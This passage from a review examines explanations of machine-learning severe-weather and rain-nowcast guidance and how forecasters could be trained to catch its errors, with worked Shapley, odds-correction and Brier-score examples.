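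Explanations take time to read and may make a wrong forecast more convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review that is not about weather, describes a 100-person experiment in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. It also reports that moderately detailed explanations raised trust when a system's decision went against people's expectations, but had little effect when it matched them. If forecasters react the same way, explanations will influence them most when they disagree with the guidance. That helps when the guidance is right, but forecasters may give up a correct override when it is wrong.

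### What explanations can reveal

The simplest explanation is a list of the inputs that most affect the model's output across many storms. A forecaster who is learning a tool can use the list to check that the model depends on sensible inputs. But the list is the same for every storm, so it can't show why a particular storm got a 60% probability, and it may leave out an input that matters most in an unusual storm.

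Other methods divide a single prediction among its inputs. The best known uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when each is added. Suppose a model gives a tornado probability of 10% before it has any details of a storm, 30% with only the storm's rotation, 15% with only the instability of the air, and 60% with both. Rotation adds 20 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 32.5 points. Instability adds 5 or 30, so its share is 17.5. The two shares add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

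These shares don't show how much the model depends on the combination. The separate effects of rotation and instability total only 25 points. The other 25 appear only when both are present, and the method splits them evenly between the two. A forecaster who sees bars of 32.5 and 17.5 can't tell that the probability would fall by 45 points without the rotation.

With dozens of inputs, explanation software needs shortcuts, and different methods can give different answers. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the Shapley method with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. On data about loan applicants, the results from LIME and one Shapley version showed that being older often lowered the predicted risk of bad credit, while those from the other Shapley version showed almost no effect beyond the youngest applicants. The three methods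 largely agreed on a weather dataset, but the paper cautions that agreement between methods does not show that the model is correct.

For radar images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the forecast. It can show that a nowcast for a town depends on a storm upstream, or on stray echoes from the ground. It does not show what the model inferred from those parts of the image, such as whether the storm would grow or decay. *WP-MIP* (2026), which describes a project to compare AI and physics-based weather models, says that the atmosphere's nonlinear behaviour limits explanation methods borrowed from other fields.

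An explanation can accurately describe how the model reached its output even when the radar data are wrong. If large hail contaminates the velocity data, the explanation may list strong rotation as the main reason for a high tornado probability, just as it would for a real tornado. The forecaster still has to check the radar data to find the error.

### The graphics in the 2022 trial

In the 2022 trial of machine-learning guidance with WoFS, participants could click on a storm's projected track to open an explanatory graphic. For the chosen hazard, it showed where the storm's values for five predictors fell within the range from past storms with severe weather reports. Forecasters could quickly see whether each value was low or high compared with those storms.

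The models used many more than five inputs. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2020) describes 113 predictors for each storm track, covering the storm itself, the surrounding air and the track's shape. The developers chose the five by combining several ranking methods with their own expertise. For a given hazard, the five were the same for every storm and for both kinds of model in the trial, random forests and logistic regression.

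Logistic regression is simple enough to explain exactly. It multiplies each predictor by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a total, z, which it converts to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The graphic showed only whether each predictor's value was typical of past severe storms. It did not show how much each predictor added to z, although the developers could have included this.

The graphic also left out storms that had not produced severe weather. Suppose 80% of severe storms formed in air at least as unstable as today's, but so did 75% of the other storms. Today's value would look like a sign of danger on the graphic, but it would hardly help a forecaster tell the two groups apart.

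Most participants rated the graphics at least somewhat useful, though slightly less useful than the probabilities. Many still wrote that they had barely used the graphics because they were unfamiliar with them or unsure how to change an outlook in response. Some felt overloaded with information. Many were neutral about the effect on their confidence, while others felt more confident because they understood the model's inputs better.

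Flora and colleagues also showed participants a picture of two versions, one with the same predictors for every storm and one with predictors chosen for the particular storm. The storm-specific version was the most common choice, followed by "no preference". One participant wanted the fixed list where severe wind is common and the storm-specific one where it is rare. Participants were reacting to a static picture and had not used the storm-specific version to make a forecast.

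The trial can't show whether the graphics improved anyone's outlooks, because everyone who had the machine-learning guidance also had the graphics. Testing that would have required a third group with the probabilities alone.

### Whether opacity puts forecasters off

*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) found few differences between how forecasters and researchers evaluated machine-learning products and how they evaluated other guidance. The study surveyed participants at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed to examine a common assumption among developers, that forecasters hesitate to use machine learning because they can't see how it works.

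This counts against the idea that forecasters demand more transparency from machine learning than from other guidance. They can't trace by hand how a physics-based ensemble produced a particular storm either, but they still use ensembles. However, these opinions came from people at a testbed, who are probably keener than most on new tools.

Forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably in what they thought would make a new product succeed in operations. Developers who guess which explanations forecasters need may therefore be wrong. Harrison and colleagues stress the need for explainable product behaviour and thorough training. Explaining a product's behaviour doesn't always require showing its calculations. For example, a forecaster who knows that wind farms trigger false TORP detections can account for a strange value without a list of inputs.

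### Explaining a rain nowcast in South Korea

The most relevant user study for rain warnings tested explanations of a deep-learning nowcast from South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences. The model takes an hour of radar images and predicts no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) spent about a year discussing with the institute what forecasters needed to know, and settled on three things: how well the model performs in different types of rain, why it made a forecast, and its confidence at each location.

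Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map by deleting the most highly rated parts of the radar image and measuring how much worse the forecast became. If a heat map correctly marks the areas the model relies on, deleting them should quickly worsen the forecast. The method that did best on this test still produced maps that were hard to interpret. In one monsoon case, it highlighted the edge of the radar's coverage, probably because rain was arriving from beyond it, which they regard as an artefact. In another, it highlighted a mountain range where moist air from two seas was converging. Experts found this convincing, but the model had no wind data, so the match does not show that it had learned the physical process.

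Heat maps averaged over 75 cases were more useful. They showed that each point in the forecast depended mainly on radar data within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers that distance in two and a half hours, so forecasts further ahead may be guesses about rain that is still outside the area the model uses. Forecasters can benefit from this finding without seeing a heat map, because the developers can explain it in a sentence.

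Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration then rated three versions of the interface. One showed only the forecast, one added the three explanations, and one simplified the heat maps and added other weather maps. The forecasters trusted the forecast more in both versions with explanations. But they found the heat maps hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use them or the confidence display in practice, because they often have to decide quickly.

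Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased "decision utility" as well as trust. However, they asked for ratings on a five-point scale and did not measure decisions. They also had too few participants to generalise from, and never tested whether the forecasters could recognise a bad nowcast.

*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a related search tool that explains a forecast by finding similar past cases. The tool compares patterns inside a nowcasting network, not just the radar images. It returns the three closest past rain systems, each with the probabilities of its five most likely mechanisms, such as a typhoon or a stationary front. The interface was ready for use on the Korean agency's internal network, but in tests slightly under half of the top three matches had the right label.

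Such an explanation could mislead. For example, melting snow produces a strong radar echo, called a bright band, that can look like heavy rain. The tool labelled bright-band cases as convection, the process that drives thunderstorms, with nearly 100% certainty. The paper suggests that this certainty could alert people to a possible overestimate. But a real thunderstorm might well get the same label with the same certainty, so a forecaster with no other evidence could easily take the label as support for a wrong forecast.

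### Rejecting wrong guidance

No published study appears to have shown that explanations help warning forecasters reject wrong guidance. The Korean and WoFS studies measured trust, confidence and usefulness. In *XALIGN*, three specialists, one of them in meteorological data, all agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But two of them were unsure why the model had made its prediction, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues did not test whether any of the three could spot a wrong prediction.

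Newer models often come with explanations. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (2026) describes a network that predicts radar images up to 30 minutes ahead, together with several measures of which variables and regions mattered most. Its conclusions cover the model's skill and inputs, not how forecasters used the explanations.

Evidence from outside weather forecasting is mixed. Flora and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Gunning and others, which found that explanations helped mainly when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. This is the best support for the hope that explanations help forecasters judge guidance, but the same paper found that the effort of reading them could worsen people's performance. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment described earlier, people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations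 than without. Flora and colleagues also cite research in which explanations helped advanced users more, while novices were more likely to overtrust the AI. Experienced forecasters may therefore benefit more than the lay people in most experiments.

Whether an explanation helps probably depends on what the forecaster does next. One forecaster interviewed by Cains and colleagues saw a high supercell probability in an unexpected place and wanted to know the inputs so they could look at each one. Another expected that knowing how a product was derived would save time, because "then I don't need to check all the other parameters." The first forecaster would have a chance of finding bad data that the second might miss.

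An explanation also can't list information the model never had, such as a spotter's report of a funnel cloud.

Researchers could adapt the design of *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), in which lay people judged a model's classifications of 15 skin images. The experiment varied what participants learned beforehand about the model's performance and limits. Participants earned a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of each prediction, so they gained nothing from simply being trusting or sceptical. A version for forecasters would present the same guidance with an explanation, with a record of past performance, or with neither, and compare the forecasters' judgements. It would need to include cases in which the guidance was right, because an explanation that made forecasters doubt everything would seem helpful if they were tested only on wrong guidance.

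### Past performance in similar storms

The guidance's track record would often be more useful than an explanation. A forecaster in Nevada, for example, would learn more from a note that most of TORP's flags in the Western Region are wrong than from the list of radar measurements behind a probability.

Forecasters seem to value this kind of information. In the survey by Cains and colleagues, at least half rated verification and failure modes as essential. Input rankings and heat maps, which were a single item, fell short of half for both training and operations, as did knowing how the model weights each input. One forecaster wanted training before the storm season on how the probabilities were derived, rather than an explanation to consult on the day.

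The Korean project shows what better reliability information can involve. The nowcast was badly overconfident at longer range, so Kim and colleagues rescaled its probabilities without changing the predicted rain category. They measured the improvement by sorting forecasts into groups with similar stated confidence:

Calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

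The error fell from 32 percentage points to 0.3 for forecasts six hours ahead, but only from 23 to 17 for forecasts four hours ahead, so the confidence display could still mislead forecasters. These averages also weight every point on the map equally. Because heavy rain covers little of most maps, its probabilities could be poor even when the overall error is small.

Reliability information is harder to provide for the storms that matter most. The Korean nowcast did best one hour ahead in inland cyclones, but the labelled data contained only 24 examples of that type. Even with 40 similar storms to go on, if the guidance got 12 right, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 45%. A display should give the number of past cases beside the success rate, or forecasters may read too much into the rate.

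The search tool for similar rain cases could supply some of this information, but it shows past radar images and mechanisms, not how well the nowcast did in those cases. Adding the forecast and outcome for each case would let a forecaster see whether the model had repeatedly overestimated similar rain.

A tool's past performance can't reveal a fault that affects only today's data. Even a tool with an excellent record can fail if side-lobe echoes create false rotation in the latest scan. A short list of the inputs behind the probability, linked to the radar data they came from, could help a forecaster find such a fault. Forecasters would need to open the list only when the guidance surprised them or when a decision depended on that guidance.

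## Training forecasters to use learned guidance

Forecasters have little time during a storm to look up where a model tends to fail, so they need to learn this beforehand and ideally practise catching the model's mistakes. The United States already has the instructors and simulators for such practice, but its warning courses mostly cover radar and storms.

### How American forecasters learn to warn

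New National Weather Service forecasters take the Radar & Applications Course (RAC), which began in 1990 as three and a half weeks of classes in Norman, Oklahoma. It now takes over 100 hours, according to its student orientation. Students do most of it online and need 70–80% to pass each quiz. They then spend five days in Norman, usually in teams of three, working through past storms that a simulator replays at their original speed. Instructors want them to be able to draw up and issue a warning in under two minutes by the end, according to a National Weather Service lesson.

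In 2026 the Weather Service merged the division that ran this course into a new Operations Training Unit. CIWRO's *Operations Training Unit* (2026) reports that 455 newly hired forecasters have trained in warning operations since 2021. The simulator runs the same software as a real warning desk, and a cloud version lets forecasters practise in their own offices. In some exercises, instructors score forecasters and review the results with them.

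Forecasters mostly take the National Weather Service's advanced courses in their second and third years. The 2024 course on severe storms took about 26 hours, including 45 minutes on weather models. The agency's nine-hour *Warning Operations Course* on human factors is more relevant to how forecasters rely on guidance. It covers intuition and other habits of thought, teaches forecasters how to trace the cause of a mistake, and ends with a two-hour simulation.

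### What they learn about machine learning

The National Weather Service's topic descriptions for the 2026 radar course don't mention machine learning, although individual lessons on radar algorithms may cover it. The course teaches forecasters to recognise side-lobe echoes and interference from wind farms. Both can cause false detections in TORP, the tornado algorithm, so forecasters who have taken the course may already know how to spot some of TORP's errors, even if they have never used it.

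ProbSevere, which gives each storm a probability of severe weather, has its own training. The training division's product guide directs forecasters to a ProbSevere lesson, and CIRA's *SHyMet*, an online satellite course, includes an optional 45-minute one. That optional lesson was last updated in 2019, six years before the current version of ProbSevere became operational. The objectives in CIRA's *Describe the NOAA/CIMSS ProbSevere Product version 2* include the product's data sources, its advantages, case studies and validation statistics, but not its failures.

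CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) covers the current version and its limitations. It lists greater confidence in warning decisions among the product's main uses, but more confidence helps only if the decisions are good. In a 2022 talk to forecasters, Cintineo and colleagues explained that the new models could more easily overfit, or learn quirks of the training data that won't recur in later storms. This is useful background, but forecasters can't use it to identify which individual probabilities are unreliable.

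NOAA also teaches machine learning to people who want to build weather models. NOAA EPIC's *Advancing Weather Prediction with AI* describes a 2026 short course in which participants developed, ran and verified AI forecasts. A warning forecaster would learn how such models work, but would still need practice using them under time pressure.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. The World Meteorological Organization has a list of satellite skills for forecasters, and CIRA notes which of its lessons teach them, but it lists none of these skills for the ProbSevere lesson. Germany compared a new global AI model with other models every day, which gave forecasters experience of it in their own weather before they had to depend on it, though this was not a course.

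### Testbed weeks

Forecasters can also learn about new guidance during a week at the Hazardous Weather Testbed. *Analysis of End User Access of Warn-on-Forecast Guidance Products* (Wilson, Gallo and colleagues, 2021) describes ten forecasters who tried WoFS, the ensemble of physics-based storm forecasts. They spent the first day learning to use its website, took an online lesson and practised drawing outlooks. The researchers left the first evening's results out of the study because they had given the forecasters so much help.

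In the 2022 trial of machine learning with WoFS, participants rated the previous day's outlooks against storm reports, radar estimates of hail and warnings issued by offices, and could learn from the results. Flora and colleagues thought a week was too short for much learning to affect their comparison, and concluded that forecasters needed more training and exposure to benefit fully from the guidance.

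Few forecasters get to take part in a testbed. The Weather Service participants in 2022 came from 25 of its 122 local offices, and regional managers had chosen them from volunteers. Testbeds are a good place to try out training materials, but they can't train the whole workforce.

### What training has to achieve

A forecaster needs to know what a model learned from, partly because this affects what its probabilities mean. TORP's developers trained it on 166,145 data points from 2011 to 2016, of which 10.4% were tornadic, according to *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*. If tornadoes are rarer among the places a model examines at the warning desk than in its training data, its probabilities will tend to be too high. When nothing else differs, the correction is:

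Corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a tornado at the desk / odds of a tornado in the training data)

Suppose such a model gives a probability of 50%, or odds of 1, and only 2% of the places it examines in operational use are tornadic, a figure chosen for illustration. The corrected odds are 1 × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.104 / 0.896), or about 0.18, which is a probability of 15%. Developers can build this correction into a model, but the automated probabilities that offices received in the 2025 review were too high at every level, and a mismatch like this is one possible reason.

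Training should tell forecasters how often an event has occurred in their region when a tool gave it a 50% probability, and whether that probability refers to a storm or a place. They should not have to do this calculation while a storm approaches a town.

Forecasters also need three habits that they can learn only by practising:

- Form a view of the storm before looking at the guidance. Otherwise they can't tell whether they agree with it or have simply adopted it.
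- Check the data behind a surprising probability, especially where hail, side lobes or distance from the radar may have affected it.
- Keep working some storms without guidance, in case skill at reading radar fades with disuse.

### Lectures and lessons

Lessons are the easiest way to teach facts about a model, and they can correct known misunderstandings. Many meteorologists misread WoFS displays in the 2017 survey, and researchers used the results to develop informal training for later testbed participants and partner offices. Choosing what to teach this way is sensible, but Wilson, Gallo and colleagues don't report whether the training reduced the errors.

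Knowing how a model works may also raise forecasters' trust in it without improving their judgement. Most of the forecasters interviewed about new guidance trusted it more after reading how it worked, before they had seen it succeed or fail in a storm. A lecture that only urges caution could be just as unhelpful, because forecasters need to learn which outputs to doubt.

### Repeated use

The best evidence on learning through use comes from the trial of WoFS at the Weather Prediction Center's Metwatch desk for flash floods. *The NOAA Weather Prediction Center's Use and Evaluation of Experimental Warn-on-Forecast System* (Wilson, Yussouf and colleagues, 2023) analyses 85 surveys that the desk's meteorologists completed about their real shifts.

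WoFS slightly increased workload in 49 of the responses, greatly increased it in six, and made no difference in the other 30. In a handful of events, meteorologists reported that the extra work had shrunk with repeated use because they had learned which products to open first and could take in the information faster. Others kept their workload down by checking only a few products when they were busy.

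They also learned to use imperfect forecasts. In one case, WoFS put storms in south-west Oklahoma at the wrong time and place, but it consistently showed a cluster with at least a 50% chance of producing more than three inches of rain. The meteorologist allowed for the errors and issued an alert. Wilson and colleagues say forecasters tend to allow for such errors once they are comfortable with WoFS. On another day, WoFS predicted far too many storms in the wrong area, and the meteorologist ignored it.

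These results show that experienced users worked more efficiently, but the researchers had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so they could not tell whether those users made better decisions. Two meteorologists, both collaborators on the project, wrote 59 of the 85 responses, so the survey mostly describes how two keen users learned. Meteorologists gave WoFS more weight when it matched their own expectations. Repeated use could strengthen that habit unless they check how often the guidance was right when they disagreed with it.

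Teaching everyone an efficient order in which to open the products might help, but until someone tests a standard sequence, offices should treat it as a starting point for beginners. In the 2019 testbed, pairs of forecasters working on the same weather chose more similar sequences of WoFS products in events where they scored well. But those events may have been easier, with an obvious threat that led both people to the same products.

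Next-day verification can correct impressions that forecasters form during a storm, provided they check harmless storms as well as memorable ones. In *Torp adding value over ProbSvr*, a testbed forecaster posting as Flash (2024) judged TORP superior on one tornado because it gave a probability well over 50%, while ProbSevere stayed below about 35%. TORP did do better on that tornado, but if it had also given over 50% to ten harmless storms that day, a full comparison might have favoured ProbSevere.

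### Replays and feedback

Replays let instructors show forecasters failures they might otherwise not see for years. *Collaborative Exploration of Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance for NWS Forecast Operations* (Wilson, Burke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 simulation with 16 forecasters. The researchers chose storms for which WoFS had given both useful and misleading signals. They used events from 2018 outside the local forecasters' region so that participants would be unlikely to remember the outcome. One replay lasted 3.5 hours and the other 6.5, with storm reports arriving as the weather unfolded.

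The WoFS study was designed to find out how forecasters might use the system, so it did not test whether the misleading signals taught anyone to rely on it more wisely. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias is more common when an aid is consistently accurate, which gives some reason to expect that seeing misleading signals would help. A replay in which the guidance is always right could therefore be worse preparation than one in which it sometimes fails.

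Feedback on a forecaster's own overrides is harder to give, because the instructor needs to know what the forecaster thought before seeing the guidance. Existing courses provide related feedback. The severe-storm course includes a forecasting contest with a live discussion of the results, and *A Case in Experiential Learning*, by Spannagle, Holtz and colleagues, describes an earlier contest from 2011. Weekly scores seem to have made Snellman's forecasters try harder, but that doesn't show they learned more about when the guidance failed.

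Feedback based only on outcomes can teach the wrong lesson. A forecaster who rejects a sound 60% tornado probability and then sees no tornado might conclude that the override was right. The instructor should ask what evidence justified the override and show how other storms with similar evidence turned out.

Practising without guidance probably has the least direct evidence behind it. It makes sense as a way to maintain skill, and it shows forecasters how well they forecast alone, which they need to know before deciding when to defer to the guidance.

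### A sample exercise

This exercise combines several of these methods. It is an untested illustration with invented numbers. Forecasters work alone through an hour of replayed weather with six rotating storms, then spend an hour discussing their decisions. The guidance is a TORP-like probability of a tornado in the next 30 minutes.

The instructor has chosen storms C and D because the guidance was wrong about each for a reason the forecaster could discover. In storm C, large hail has corrupted the velocity data, but a second radar shows only weak rotation. Storm D is far from the radar, so the guidance underestimates it, but it has a hook shape and a trained spotter has reported a funnel cloud. The instructor should take all the storms from outside the model's training period, because a model usually does better on storms it was trained on.

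At each storm's decision point, the forecaster follows the same steps:

1. With the guidance hidden, spend two minutes on the radar and reports. Record a probability, whether to warn, and the main reason.
2. See the guidance, take one more minute, and record all three again. The software logs which radar images the forecaster opens.
3. Continue the replay without learning the outcome until the discussion.

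One forecaster's results might look like this:

| Storm | First judgement | Guidance | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tight rotation | 60% | 80% | 75% | Tornado |
| B: weak rotation | 15% | 10% | 10% | None |
| C: hail corrupts the data | 20% | 75% | 50% | None |
| D: distant storm, funnel reported | 60% | 10% | 40% | Tornado |
| E: rotation in a line of storms | 30% | 60% | 50% | Tornado |
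| F: broad rotation | 30% | 25% | 25% | None |

The instructor scores each probability with the Brier score:

Score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a tornado and 0 for none, and a lower score is better. For storm C, the first judgement scores 0.20² = 0.04 and the final one 0.50² = 0.25. The averages are:

| | First judgement | Guidance alone | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary storms | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
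| Two storms with faulty guidance | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| All six | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The guidance halved the forecaster's error on the ordinary storms but tripled it on the two with faults, so the overall score hardly changed. The forecaster already doubted the guidance somewhat on those two, moving about half of the way toward it on storm C and 40% on storm D, compared with at least two-thirds on the others. The discussion should therefore focus on how to check the velocity data and how much weight to give a spotter's report. If the forecaster just learned to trust the tool less, they would lose much of the gain on the ordinary storms.

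The written reasons also matter, since a forecaster who stayed at 20% for storm C because "the algorithm is useless" would get an excellent score without having noticed the hail. The instructor would also score the warnings for hits, false alarms and lead time, because a good probability doesn't help the town if it comes too late.

Six storms are enough for a discussion but far too few to grade anyone. Half of these storms produced tornadoes, a much higher share than forecasters normally see, and two of the six had faulty guidance. Trainers should vary the number of faults between exercises and include none in some, so that forecasters don't come to expect two. Trainers could get stronger evidence by pooling results from many people on the same storms. The Weather Service had such data from three workshops in 2000, which Wood and Quoetone describe in *Evaluating warning verification statistics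 and methodologies for displaced real-time (DRT) scenarios*. To find out whether the exercise worked, trainers would test forecasters several months later on new storms with different faults, and compare them with colleagues who had practised only with sound guidance.

### Staff time and model updates

Weather Service staff have completed 121,354 hours of CIWRO's training since 2021. This averages roughly 12 hours a year per person, assuming 2,000 operational meteorologists over about five years. Two such exercises a year for everyone would add 8,000 hours a year, about a third more. Colleagues would also have to cover participants' shifts, and each office would need someone to lead the discussions.

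Offices could save some of this time by replacing existing lessons. The National Weather Service offered short surveys in its 2023 seasonal refresher training to help offices decide which lessons to assign. Offices could use similar questions about guidance to identify the forecasters who most need the exercise, although a quiz can't show how someone will react to an incorrect 75% probability during an outbreak.

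Replays let all forecasters train on rare storms, and CIWRO is building a large library of replays. To teach forecasters to use learned guidance, the library would need to keep the guidance as forecasters saw it at the time, along with the radar data. If trainers reran an old storm through a newer model, the model might not make the error they wanted to show.

Forecasters' knowledge of a model can also go out of date as soon as the model is updated. ProbSevere's hail and wind models, for example, improved more in version 3 than its tornado model did. A forecaster who had learned to lower the old hail probabilities might keep lowering the new ones, even if they were now accurate. Suppose hail occurred 40% of the time when the old version gave a 60% probability, but occurs 60% of the time when the new version does. Lowering 60% to 40% would have corrected the old forecast, but would make the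 new one 20 points too low.

The National Weather Service already trains forecasters on changes to its radar software. In February 2026, its training website featured a lesson on the latest update, Build 24. The agency could do the same for learned models. Trainers would run the old and new versions of a model on the same archived storms and show forecasters the cases where the probabilities changed most, including any where the new version did worse. Radar updates need the same check, because they can alter a model's inputs even if the model doesn't change. Before a switch, offices could also display both versions side by side for a few weeks, so forecasters could compare them on local storms while the familiar version was still available.
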